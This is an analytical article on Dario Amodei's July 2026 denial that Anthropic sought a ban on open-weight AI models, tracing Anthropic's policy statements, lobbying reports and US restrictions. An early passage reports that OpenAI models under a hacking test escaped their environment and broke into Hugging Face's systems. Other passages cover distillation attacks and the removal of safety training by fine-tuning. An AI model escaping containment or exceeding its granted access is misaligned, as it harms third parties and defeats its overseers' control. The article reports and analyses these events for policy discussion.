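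As an example of alignment problems, Amodei links to a report on a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Mishcon de Reya, OpenAI was testing its own models' hacking ability with some safeguards turned down when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Because these were closed models run by their own developer, the incident supports Amodei's view that closed models need testing too, but it is not evidence that open models are riskier.

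He then admits that a ban "*would* protect US AI companies from competition", but says this "has never been my goal". Of his admissions, his critics found this one the most useful.

Amodei's argument works against the particular ban he describes, but he leaves out a worry that officials had. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #179 Part 2* that the White House saw the use of Chinese models, "at least in places that matter", as a security risk in itself. An official could accept everything Amodei says about secret military models and criminals and still want to keep Chinese models out of, say, a power company's systems. Amodei says he does not regard such bans as "a useful measure", but his argument shows at most that they would not address his own "most serious national security concerns".

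His argument also applies only to bans on use. If nobody can monitor or recall published weights, that is a reason to prevent the publication of dangerous models, and a ban on publication would hinder criminals as well as lawful businesses. Amodei proposes testing to address this problem.

### The three measures he supports

Amodei says he and Anthropic have "consistently advocated for" three measures. The first is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and other workarounds. He relies on the scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. China can make only a limited number of chips itself, so he concludes that it "cannot build more powerful models than the US without US chips". He considers these restrictions the most direct protection against a more powerful authoritarian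 AI. He thinks they would also reduce misuse indirectly, by hampering the training of models that US law can't reach.

This claim is about who leads, so Kimi K3's closeness to the best American models does not refute it. Critics instead argue that cutting off American chips mainly helps China's chip industry grow, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

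Amodei also wants action against "industrial-scale distillation operations". He says distillation lets Chinese developers partly evade the limits on chips, because it takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch. In his view it can bring them "within a few months" of the United States, but not level with it. He links to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a February report in which the company accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic acknowledged in the same report that distillation is a common and legitimate way for developers to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

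That is presumably why Amodei specifies "industrial-scale", though he doesn't say where industrial scale begins. He accepts that many of the companies involved publish their weights, but says this matters far less than the backing their operations get from "an authoritarian state". He offers no evidence of state backing in the main text. PPC Land reports that he explains in a footnote why Anthropic wants the government's help. He says the company bans the accounts it catches, but often finds them only after a great deal of distillation has happened, and the operators use large numbers of fake accounts that keep changing.

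Compulsory safety testing is the measure that matters most for open-weight models. Amodei wants "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He speaks warmly of industry proposals that would cover the most capable models from any country and exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. In his view, whether open models are riskier, and whether anyone can reduce the risk, should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He does not say who would run the tests or how capable a model must be before they apply.

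Amodei describes support for testing as "close to a consensus", and there is some evidence for this. According to PPC Land, President Trump signed an order in June reviving a safety review before release. Mowshowitz quotes a reporter's summary in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was open to mandatory testing but thought the "right version matters a lot". Support for compulsory tests is harder to find among advocates of open models. In the July letter on Nvidia's site, the signatories praise rigorous evaluation but want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Amodei, by contrast, wants to catch dangerous abilities before anyone has used them to do harm.

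He also mentions research on "modular training strategies" as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. On 28 July Anthropic added the post's only marked correction, a note that this research was a collaboration with another company, AE Studio. AE Studio says the method keeps dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, in separate modules that the developer can remove before release without affecting the model's other abilities. Anyone can train a published model further, so the method's value depends largely on how hard it would be to put the knowledge back. Still, a company that wanted to get rid of all open-weight models would have little reason to work on this.

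Amodei says testing "would need to be global" to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China, too, has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI. He does not say what the United States should do about Chinese models if China refuses. American authorities cannot stop a developer in Beijing from publishing weights. They could bar American businesses from using or hosting an untested model, but this is close to the ban that Amodei says would do nothing to stop misuse.

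### What he accepts and rejects in the July letter

Towards the end, Amodei says he agrees with much of the July letter. He accepts that open weights expand access to AI, give customers greater control and strengthen competition, though he adds the qualifier "at least for some use cases". He also accepts the signatories' proposal to deal with distillation through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks", which he says is the same measure he had just described. They may agree less than it appears, because the signatories were trying to protect a common technique from sweeping restrictions, while Amodei wants to deter a rival state.

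Amodei rejects the claims that open-weight models "necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards" and that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". He thinks the opposite is at least as likely in both cases. In biology, for example, he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, as evidence of how long a defence takes.

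The signatories had been more cautious than this suggests. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety and that defenders need models comparable to those the attackers have, but they did not say that defenders would gain more than attackers. By adding "necessarily", Amodei gave himself an easier claim to reject. The signatories also discussed attacks on computer systems and never mentioned biology, so they could be right about software even if Amodei is right about biological viruses.

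Amodei does not respond to the letter's argument that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, or to its request that the government avoid "premature restrictions" on open ones. He does not say outright why Anthropic refused to sign, but the only apparent reason in the post is the disagreement about safety.

### How the post answers the four charges

Amodei directly denies, more than once, that Anthropic sought to ban open-weight AI. Mishcon de Reya's lawyers accepted this, writing that Anthropic had not called for a ban and wanted narrower restrictions.

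His answer to the charge about his motives is also direct but very brief. He concedes that a ban, which he opposes, would benefit Anthropic, but denies that this was ever his aim and says he has held the same positions for years. The Decoder saw some support for this in his warnings about Anthropic's own models, which had helped to prompt the government's restrictions on them in June. But he does not say what Anthropic would gain from a crackdown on distillation, which he supports. The Next Web considered Anthropic the company with "the most direct commercial injury" from the practice. Anthropic had also accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of using 25,000 fake accounts to hold 29 million exchanges with Claude.

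Amodei answers the charge about the rule's effect mostly by implication. The rule would apply to closed models too, and smaller developers would be exempt. Mishcon de Reya called an exemption based on capability "the right structure", but added that AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone. Amodei leaves it to the tests to determine whether a very capable open-weight model could ever pass. Mowshowitz, who thought the post entirely reasonable, took the testing measure to mean that developers could release such models only once they had mitigated the risks. Amodei does not say this explicitly, but it fits Anthropic's proposal in June that the government should be able to block models that fail. Mowshowitz also believes that open-weight frontier models are unsafe and that "nothing can fix this". If he is right on both points, the rule would keep the most capable models closed, much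 as Iaso feared.

Amodei does not respond to the lobbying charge. He does not say what Anthropic's staff had told officials about open-weight models, or whether they had discussed the restrictions then under consideration. He links to Axios' report of 20 July for the news that officials were considering a ban. That report also contained an anonymous claim that leading laboratories or their allies kept bringing officials the idea of a ban, every three to five months according to PPC Land. His phrase "never advocated", taken at face value, would rule out a proposal for a ban from Anthropic itself, but not one from an ally, or private support for narrower limits on Chinese models.

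## What Anthropic had said about open weights before July 2026

From 2023 onwards, Amodei and Anthropic warned that openly releasing very capable models would become dangerous, and they named conditions that developers should meet before releasing any model. Neither the warnings nor the conditions were requests for a ban, but in March 2024 Anthropic published a condition so hard to meet that it comes close to ruling out the models it covers. That condition is the strongest evidence against the "never" in Amodei's rebuttal.

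### The comment of June 2023

In June 2023 Anthropic sent its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency that had asked how to hold AI developers to account. Anthropic did not discuss open-source models in the comment, but some of its requests would have affected them.

Anthropic wanted the government to require outside "red teaming", in which experts attack a model to find its faults, before a developer released any advanced system. In the version on its website, Anthropic called this "a precondition for developers who are releasing advanced AI systems". It also wanted researchers to establish a risk threshold. If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to notify regulators and "halt deployment" until someone had worked out suitable safeguards.

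Anthropic also argued that auditors should be able to fine-tune a model, or train it further on data they choose, because a criminal might do the same. The developer of a closed model can reply that it doesn't let customers fine-tune the model, or that it screens those who do. A developer that publishes weights can't make either claim, so this kind of audit would be harder for open models to pass.

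Anthropic also suggested that the government could explore "tracking the export of model weights and code" for models above some level of capability. A strict rule of this kind would be hard to reconcile with open release, because nobody can track every copy of a file that anyone may download. But Anthropic gave the idea only one line in a list of possible components of regulation, which is too little to count as advocating a ban.

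Anthropic opposed rules based mainly on a model's size. It wanted regulators to judge models by what they could do, and accepted computing power only as a temporary criterion, suggesting that developers confidentially register training runs of more than about 10^26 calculations. Amodei's support in July 2026 for exempting less capable models follows the same principle.

### The Senate hearing of July 2023

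Amodei first discussed open models at length before Congress on 25 July 2023, when he testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee as Anthropic's chief executive. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, testified alongside him.

His prepared statement was mostly about biology. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, reported that Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The models of the time could supply some of the specialised knowledge, but incompletely and unreliably. He expected that within two or three years they might supply all of it unless developers added safeguards. He made no policy request in this passage, but warned that even if careful companies added safeguards, bad actors could build their own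 AI, steal a model, or "repurpose open-source models if powerful enough open-source models become available".

His first recommendation was to secure the AI "supply chain", from chipmaking machines to finished models. He described trained systems as vulnerable to "export" through "cybertheft or uncontrolled release". The only measure he attached to this passage was stricter cybersecurity at companies that store frontier models, which would protect weights from theft but wouldn't stop a company from publishing its own. A critic could still read the passage as a call to keep American weights from being published, because publishing weights is a release that the developer can't control, and Amodei used nearly the same phrase for it in his spoken answers.

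He also wanted the law to make developers put new models through "a rigorous battery of safety tests", which the models would have to pass while still being built and again ahead of their release. Seven companies had just made voluntary commitments at the White House, and he wanted legislation to go further by requiring models to meet set standards. He acknowledged that this might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that the slowdown might be necessary.

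Under the proposal Amodei made to Congress in 2023, a developer could not release a model that failed the required tests, openly or otherwise. In that sense he asked for a power to prohibit particular releases, not for a rule against open release. The tests could also have been broader than the cyber, biological and alignment tests in his July 2026 post. In 2023 he gave priority to national security but suggested that the tests might extend to bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety and copyright, a list that a small open-model developer would have found much harder to satisfy.

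#### The answer on open source

Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, raised open source near the end of the hearing. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he said that people had adapted Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make sexual images without the subjects' consent, and that he and Senator Josh Hawley had written to Meta about its Llama model.

Bengio answered first. He said he had been a "staunch advocate" of open source throughout his career, but he wanted the government to define which systems were dangerous and make sure someone evaluated future releases before they went out. He also repeated his colleague Geoffrey Hinton's question about whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software.

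Amodei said he strongly shared Bengio's view, with several qualifications. He thought open source was good in most sciences, and that even in AI there was room for small and medium-sized models. He called the risks of the open models released so far "relatively limited" and said, taking the question narrowly, "I'm not sure I have an objection." He was concerned about where the scaling of open models was leading, which he called "a very dangerous path".

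He warned that once someone has released a model in an uncontrolled way, "it's entirely out of your hands". He thought there might be ways to release a model with guardrails that were harder to remove, and said senators should challenge the advocates of open release to find them. He also objected to the term "open source" because it suggested small developers improving each other's work, while he was talking about big companies that spent tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. He thought those companies' obligations belonged in a somewhat different category.

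He gave a strong warning but did not say what those obligations should be. Critics could most readily cite his agreement with Bengio, who had just compared open release to giving away nuclear weapons. But Bengio proposed evaluation before release, and Amodei qualified his agreement in ways that distanced him from the comparison.

Many people probably saw the warning without its qualifications. A press release from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office the next day, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, quoted Amodei on the "very dangerous path" and on losing control, but left out his remark that he might have no objection to the models already released. To someone who read only the press release, he sounds like an opponent of open models in general.

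#### Recall, and Chinese components

A less noticed exchange earlier in the hearing created a bigger problem for open weights. Blumenthal asked whether the law should require developers to be able to shut down their systems, and Amodei agreed that it should. According to Hendrix, Amodei said that tests should ideally work as "prior restraint", the American legal term for stopping something before publication. But he said tests would sometimes miss a danger, so "we also need a mechanism for recalling things", which he called common sense.

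A developer cannot recall published weights. If Congress had required every developer of a powerful model to be able to withdraw it, publishing such a model's weights would have become illegal, even if the model had passed every test. Amodei did not draw this conclusion, and nobody was discussing open models at that point, so it would be unfair to say that he advocated a ban. Such a requirement is an early example of how a rule designed around closed models could prohibit open ones without mentioning them, the kind of result that Iaso and other critics feared in 2026.

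At the same hearing, Hawley asked Amodei about limiting, or even prohibiting, components made in China. Amodei said he did not know much about that issue and would think "in the other direction", about whether American technology was ending up in the wrong places. His answer fits his later position that keeping Chinese models away from American businesses would not reduce the dangers that worry him most.

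The open language model that Blumenthal named in 2023, Llama, came from an American company, Meta, and one worry about such models was that rivals would benefit from them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted in a comment that NTIA later quoted that leading Chinese laboratories had used Llama's design and training process to build their own models. By July 2026 the strongest new open-weight models were Chinese, so American rules on release could not cover them.

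### The condition of March 2024

Anthropic set out its official view of open models most fully in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy*, a post published on 25 March 2024. The post has no named author and is written in the company's voice. Most of it argues that organisations other than the developer should test frontier models, and a short passage near the end deals with open release.

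Anthropic credited the open publication of research and models with much of the progress in AI, and acknowledged that open systems had long helped people find security weaknesses. It believed the vast majority of existing AI systems, "perhaps even all of them", were safe to release openly. But it thought full openness at the frontier might become hard to reconcile with safety. If more capable models proved able to cause serious harm, which it called an "unresolved point", developers would have to change what they published.

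Anthropic then compared two developers that discover the same dangerous ability in their models. The developer with a closed model could add classifiers, separate programs that detect and block attempts at misuse. It could also limit fine-tuning to customers whose identity it had checked, and require them by contract not to train the model for that purpose. The developer that wanted to publish weights would have to "harden the model against that misuse" through training and make it resistant to later attempts to fine-tune the dangerous behaviour back in. Anthropic admitted that its approach would be "inherently very costly" but considered it necessary.

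In 2024, developers routinely met the first half of the requirement for open models by training their models to refuse harmful requests, but no one could reliably meet the second half. In its July 2024 report on open weights, NTIA cited research in which a team stripped the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 without reducing its performance. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that outsiders can fairly easily fine-tune an openly released model for phishing or hacking, and it described technology to prevent this as something developers might one day have.

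So Anthropic had set a condition for models capable of serious misuse that no open-weight developer could then meet. In practice, it was asking developers not to publish such models until someone found a way to make them resistant to fine-tuning. Elsewhere in the post, it predicted that the law would eventually require outside testing of AI models before developers could deploy them widely. If the law had made Anthropic's condition part of that testing, it would have banned the open release of these models until such a safeguard existed.

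Amodei has a reasonable defence. Anthropic said that few existing models, and perhaps none, belonged to the restricted class, and the restriction would end once the technology existed. The company wrote about changing "norms" and did not propose a statute on open weights. It wrote that restrictions on open release would depend on "broad agreement" about which misuses were unacceptable. Most of the post is about testing, and Anthropic wanted the same independent tests for open and closed models.

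The passage therefore gives little support to the accusation that Anthropic wanted to eliminate open models. It is also in some tension with the bold sentence in Amodei's post, because a reader could fairly call a rule against publishing the most dangerous open-weight models a ban on some open-weight models. It is compatible with his closing statement that the company had not advocated a ban on them "as a category".

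#### What Anthropic admitted about its own position

In the 2024 post, Anthropic made a concession that is missing from the 2026 post. It wrote that it was "not an impartial actor", because it mainly developed proprietary systems, and that it lacked the legitimacy to decide what was acceptable in open ones. It wanted trusted outsiders to define a "narrow and serious" set of misuses. It also warned that ideas about open models, including its own, were "prone to regulatory capture", more than two years before Sacks used that phrase about companies opposed to open source.

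The concession commits Anthropic to the view that if it cannot legitimately decide which open models are acceptable, someone else has to run the tests and set the thresholds. Amodei did not say who in July 2026. A cynic might say that the company conceded this early to protect itself.

The company also discussed the cost of testing more frankly in 2024. It warned that tests that were accurate but hard to administer would favour companies with more resources. It was suspicious of industry-led consortia, which it thought might prefer expensive rules because large companies can afford them. In July 2026 Amodei wrote that recent "industry proposals" for testing had heartened him. He did not repeat the earlier warning, though welcoming a proposal does not have to mean wanting its sponsors to run the system.

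### The government's inquiry into open weights

In early 2024, Anthropic had an obvious opportunity to ask publicly for a ban if it wanted one. NTIA was collecting comments on powerful models with "widely available model weights", and received 362 comments, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. Anthropic had sent its June 2023 comment to the agency's earlier inquiry into accountability.

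There is no known Anthropic submission to the 2024 inquiry. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that promotes open-source software, did not list Anthropic in its summary of comments from a dozen companies, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and Databricks. This is weak evidence that Anthropic did not comment, because the summary also left out OpenAI, which did. NTIA quotes OpenAI's argument that it was able to disrupt government-backed hackers who were misusing GPT-4 only because it had not released the weights.

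If Anthropic did not respond to the agency's formal request for views, that is mild evidence against the charge that it sought a ban, because a company campaigning for one would probably have responded to a request on exactly that subject. But Anthropic may have preferred to make its case in private, or thought that its post of 25 March, published while the agency was gathering comments, was enough.

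According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz advised the agency to be wary of calls to treat open models differently from closed ones, especially from AI companies "seeking to insulate themselves from market competition". The summary doesn't name any of these companies. Sacks made the same accusation about Kimi K3 more than two years later.

Many commenters urged NTIA to consider only marginal risk, meaning the danger that an open model adds beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing tools. In July 2024 NTIA found too little evidence of such risk to justify restricting weights, but it kept open the option of restricting "certain future classes of model weights". Anthropic had similarly thought in March that current models were safe to publish but that future ones might not be. The main difference is that Anthropic, unlike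 NTIA, had already described what developers should have to do if the danger appeared.

### Two statements in July 2025

Anthropic's public requests were milder by the following summer. On 7 July 2025 it proposed requiring the largest developers to publish information about their systems. It suggested applying the requirement only to companies above a threshold such as $100 million in annual revenue, according to Axios (2025). The company wrote that "rigid government-imposed standards would be especially counterproductive" because methods for evaluating models go out of date within months.

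A disclosure requirement doesn't stop anyone from publishing weights, and a revenue threshold of that size would have exempted most startups. Anthropic's public position was probably furthest from a ban at this point.

It also weakens another claim in the July 2026 post, where Amodei wrote that he and Anthropic had "consistently advocated for" three measures, including mandatory safety testing. Asking companies to publish information is much weaker than asking that their models pass a test. Anthropic could correctly reply that its dislike of rigid standards was not new. Its June 2023 comment urged policymakers not to "define static standards for AI accountability", but also asked for compulsory red teaming. One can want mandatory tests without wanting officials to fix their content too early. Axios also noted that the Trump administration was not interested in strict rules, so the company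 may have asked for what it thought it could get. Even so, "consistently" overstates the record, because the request became considerably weaker in 2025 and then stronger again.

#### The "red herring" remark

At the end of the same month, Amodei called open source a "red herring" in his interview with Alex Kantrowitz. Fortune (2025) presented the remark as his answer to Nvidia and Jensen Huang, who championed "open source", and so made it sound like part of the argument about regulation.

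According to the transcript on The Singju Post, Kantrowitz had asked about business, specifically whether customers might drop Anthropic once open models became good enough. Amodei replied that when a competitor releases a model, he doesn't care whether it is open, only whether it is "better than us at the things that matter". He gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example, saying he did not think it mattered that its model was open source.

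Amodei gave several reasons. He said people can't read a model's weights as they would source code, so openness brings fewer of its usual benefits, such as many programmers each adding improvements. When Kantrowitz suggested that open models were free, Amodei answered, "It's not free." Large models are hard to run, he said, so somebody has to host them in the cloud and make them fast, and the customer pays for that. He added that cloud providers were starting to let customers fine-tune closed models, which had been one reason to want the weights.

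Amodei did not ask the government for anything in these remarks. If he meant them, they are also weak evidence against the accusation about Anthropic's motive, since a company that sees no special threat in open weights has less reason to want them prohibited. But a chief executive has a strong incentive to tell investors and customers that cheaper competitors are not a worry. One part of his forecast also looks weaker now. Hosting does cost money, as he said, but by 2026 competition between hosts was helping to draw American startups to Chinese models.

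The remark is consistent with his Senate testimony. In 2023 he argued that openness matters for safety because nobody can withdraw a published model, and in 2025 he argued that it matters little for competition.

### What changed by 2026

In the July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, Amodei wrote that he had laid out his two main fears in his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, and had held them "consistently for many years". He had raised both in 2023, when he told the Senate that AI might change "the balance of power between nations" and put the protection of chips and chipmaking equipment first among his recommendations.

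But in 2023 Amodei most wanted to draw senators' attention to misuse, above all in biology. By July 2026 he called misuse his "secondary concern", behind the fear that an authoritarian government would overtake the United States. With a hostile state as his main worry, he could call openness irrelevant. If his main worry had still been misuse, he would have had to worry about published models.

Amodei's tone had also softened, although by his own earlier timetable the danger should have been close. He had told the Senate to prepare for serious biological risks by 2025 or 2026. In those years, he no longer described open models as being on a dangerous path, but wrote that they "potentially" carried a higher risk and that testing should determine whether they did.

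Amodei also claimed that "anyone who has read my past writing" should know he does not consider bans on Chinese models useful. A reader could not have learned this from the statements of 2023 and 2024, which were about the release of models. In them, neither he nor Anthropic discussed whether American businesses should be free to use a foreign model. The closest he came was his reply to Hawley, which was about components.

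Anthropic came to want stricter enforcement even as Amodei's language about open models became milder. In June 2026 it proposed that the government be able to block frontier models that fail independent tests, which was much closer to what Amodei had asked of Congress in 2023 than to the disclosure rules of 2025.

| Date | Statement | What developers would have to do | Models or developers covered |
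|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Anthropic's comment to NTIA | Undergo outside red teaming, and halt deployment if a risky model lacks adequate safeguards | Advanced systems |
| July 2023 | Amodei's Senate testimony | Pass safety tests before release | "New and more powerful models" |
| March 2024 | Anthropic's post on testing | Undergo third-party tests, some required by law, and make dangerous open-weight models resist fine-tuning | A narrow set of the largest systems |
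| July 2025 | Anthropic's transparency proposal | Publish information about their systems | The largest developers |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's proposal on blocking releases | Pass independent tests or face a government block | Frontier models |
| July 2026 | Amodei's post on open weights | Undergo mandatory testing, with no stated consequence for failing | "All sufficiently capable models, open and closed" |

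### Whether "never" is true

The public record does not support the literal charge that Anthropic sought a ban, because the company has not asked the government in any known official text to prohibit open-weight models in general. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei and the company each explicitly accepted the open models that then existed. Sacks's prediction that Anthropic would defend limits instead of a ban describes its earlier statements better than his claim that it wanted to eliminate open source.

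The statement "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" is true as most readers would understand it, but it leaves out that the company had supported keeping the most dangerous ones unpublished. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that models should have to pass tests before release, and in 2024 Anthropic described a condition that no developer could have met for a dangerous model with published weights. The denial is therefore harder to defend if "a ban" includes a prohibition on some open-weight models. Amodei's opponents could have made a stronger case by quoting the 2024 passage than by asserting that the company wanted a ban.

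Amodei did not repeat the March 2024 condition in July 2026. Whether he had abandoned it depends on what his proposed tests would involve. If testers only question a model as its developer supplies it, an open-weight model could pass as easily as a closed one. If they also fine-tune it, as Anthropic said in 2023 that auditors should be able to do, a dangerous open-weight model would have to resist fine-tuning to pass, so the March 2024 condition would apply again.

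## What is known of Anthropic's lobbying on Chinese open-weight models

The lobbying charge is about what Anthropic told officials in private, so the company's published statements cannot settle it. The evidence comes from four news reports from summer 2026 and from mandatory federal lobbying disclosures. This evidence makes it very likely that Anthropic warned officials about Chinese open-weight models, and fairly likely that it wanted some action against the companies that make them. But no named person in any of the four reports says that Anthropic asked for a ban.

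### What the four reports allege

The allegation that critics repeated most takes up one sentence of Axios' 20 July report. A single anonymous source "close to the administration" said that every three to five months, leading AI laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. That sentence does not name Anthropic, although the article ends by describing Anthropic and OpenAI as loud supporters of safety rules that sometimes include licensing. Because the source said "or their allies", the claim could be true even if only an investor or a sympathetic campaign group, and no laboratory, had made such a proposal.

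It is also unclear what the source meant by a ban. Axios paraphrased the source, and earlier in the article it uses "de facto bans" for measures that stopped well short of prohibition. The same source told Axios that the options under discussion would have a chilling effect on American companies that rely on Chinese models, so the source was probably not neutral. Axios printed no response from Anthropic, and Amodei did not address the claim in his July post.

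Other writers then repeated the claim. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, credited it to Axios' source but wrote that the laboratories or their allies "lobby" for a ban, which is a little firmer than the original. All these versions go back to one person, though a reader who saw the claim in several places might think that several people had confirmed it.

Axios's report of 22 July does name Anthropic, but alleges much less. Its headline describes OpenAI and Anthropic as uniting "against open models", while the article describes them as warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models. As support, Axios cites Amodei's argument that developers cannot withdraw published weights, and OpenAI's complaints about distillation. The report describes no meetings and cites no leaked documents. It quotes OpenAI's spokesperson at some length but nobody from Anthropic.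 Anthropic had been making Amodei's argument in public since 2023, so it very likely made it to officials too.

The most serious allegation came from The New York Times, which reported, according to The Decoder's summary, that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, citing national security. The Times relied on more than half a dozen current and former officials in government and industry. Five of them described the options the White House was considering, which included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

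In The Decoder's account, those five people are the sources for the list of options. It is not clear how many of the Times' sources described Anthropic's lobbying, or which option they thought Anthropic favoured. Some of the sources worked in industry, where Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta were organising against the restrictions, so a few may have been describing an opponent. The Times' report is still better evidence than Axios' single source, because the Times spoke to more people and named the company. The alleged request was also narrower, for limits on Chinese companies and not on open weights in general.

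Anthropic declined to comment to the Times. That is not an admission, since companies refuse to discuss their lobbying for many reasons. But Anthropic passed up a chance to deny a specific and damaging claim, though it was willing to answer critics a month earlier or later. OpenAI responded that open and closed models both had a role.

The Information, a technology news site, made a different allegation in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*. The administration was then finishing a framework for government review of the most capable models, due by 1 August. Citing an unstated number of unnamed sources, The Information reported that the two companies had pushed to widen the review to cover competitors' models. It named Meta and SpaceXAI as the lagging competitors they had in mind. It also said the companies were raising alarms about Chinese open-source models, but did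 not report that they had asked for a ban.

This account seems to conflict with Amodei's statement in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that burden the leaders and help the companies behind them, since it describes Anthropic pushing for reviews of lagging competitors. A report in The Information may explain this. It said the companies had discussed an evaluation to decide which models needed a longer review, based on abilities such as hacking. A Meta model would then face the longer review only if it were strong. Amodei publicly asked for much the same thing in his July post. Some of the competitors preferred a review that covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, which would clearly have served their own interests too.

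Anthropic was able to comment privately to the officials writing these rules. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework and submitted edits in late July. Anthropic's edits would be better evidence of what it sought than any of the anonymous accounts, but the White House does not plan to publish even the finished framework.

### The restrictions Washington considered

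Whether Anthropic's alleged lobbying amounted to asking for a ban depends on which restriction it wanted. Officials had considered many. According to Axios, wary colleagues blocked four of them in 2025: entries on the Entity List, a security advisory, an executive order on hosting, and rules to protect supply chains. By July 2026, some of those colleagues had left, including White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and officials worried about national security had gained influence.

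The table adds two options from the Times' report.

| Measure | What it would do | Would it work as a ban on use in the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Security advisory | The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office would warn companies about Chinese laboratories | No, though cautious companies might stop using the models |
| Entity List entry | Exporters would need a licence to supply the developer with American goods or technology | Not by itself |
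| Order on hosting | American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches | Probably, for most customers who rely on a host |
| Sanctions | American companies could not do business with the developer | Partly, by stopping hosts that need an agreement with the developer |
| Ban on cloud companies' dealings with Chinese developers | The largest American hosts could not work with the developers | Largely, for hosted models |
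| Supply-chain rules | The Commerce Department could bar American companies from hosting the models or sending data to Chinese services | Yes, apart from copies that people run privately |

Axios seems to have overstated the effect of an Entity List entry when it wrote that one would effectively cut off American access without a licence. The list restricts exports *to* a company, and a business that downloads a Chinese model is not exporting anything. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) calls applying export controls to imports "puzzling". The Commerce Department had already listed the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, but Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models. In July 2026, Hugging Face used the developer's GLM-5.2 model while investigating the attack by OpenAI's models.

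Sanctions could do more because of Kimi K3's licence. A company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. If the Treasury barred American companies from dealing with Moonshot, hosts above that threshold could not lawfully sign one. A small business running its own copy would probably be unaffected.

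The supply-chain rules come closest to a ban. Just Security explains that they rest on the Commerce Department's powers over foreign information technology, which the department has used in two ways that officials could copy. In June 2024 it prohibited the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it prohibited a whole category, connected-car technology from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction, and a similar rule could cover every Chinese model at once.

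Officials and commentators discussed further options in July, including a declaration of national emergency to restrict transactions, warning letters from financial regulators, disclosure requirements and hostile congressional hearings. People familiar with the government's discussions told Axios that informal pressure was the more likely course, and one called it "slower and more durable" than a ban. Informal pressure makes the lobbying charge harder to test, because a company could encourage it by telling officials, truthfully or not, that Chinese models were insecure.

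### What the government did after July

On the night of 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", as Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. Uren thought the argument inside the administration was over and that new Entity List entries seemed certain.

He was wrong, at least for the next few months. After the industry's outcry, the administration turned to making American open models more competitive, and people in the industry told the Times that they expected no hard measures before President Xi Jinping's visit in September. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the Commerce Department had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, and the executive branch had not issued a broad policy on the practice.

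According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the framework for reviewing new models, finished at the start of August, also explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. Developers can volunteer closed models for review. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that officials were still separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the administration seemed to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition. If Anthropic had been pressing for restrictions on Chinese models, it had achieved little by then.

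A bill in Congress would go further than the White House, but only for the government's own purchases and use. On 1 October Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI models made by "foreign entities of concern". Agencies would have to remove such models from existing systems, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The bill also covers software built on the models, so an American startup could not sell the government a product built on Kimi K3.

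Section 1651 of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill is similar. It would require the Defense Department to prohibit models from ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. The prohibition would also cover "derivative models", those substantially based on a restricted model's weights or outputs, so a contractor could not get round the rule by retraining a Chinese model and renaming it. Both measures were still proposals in mid-October.

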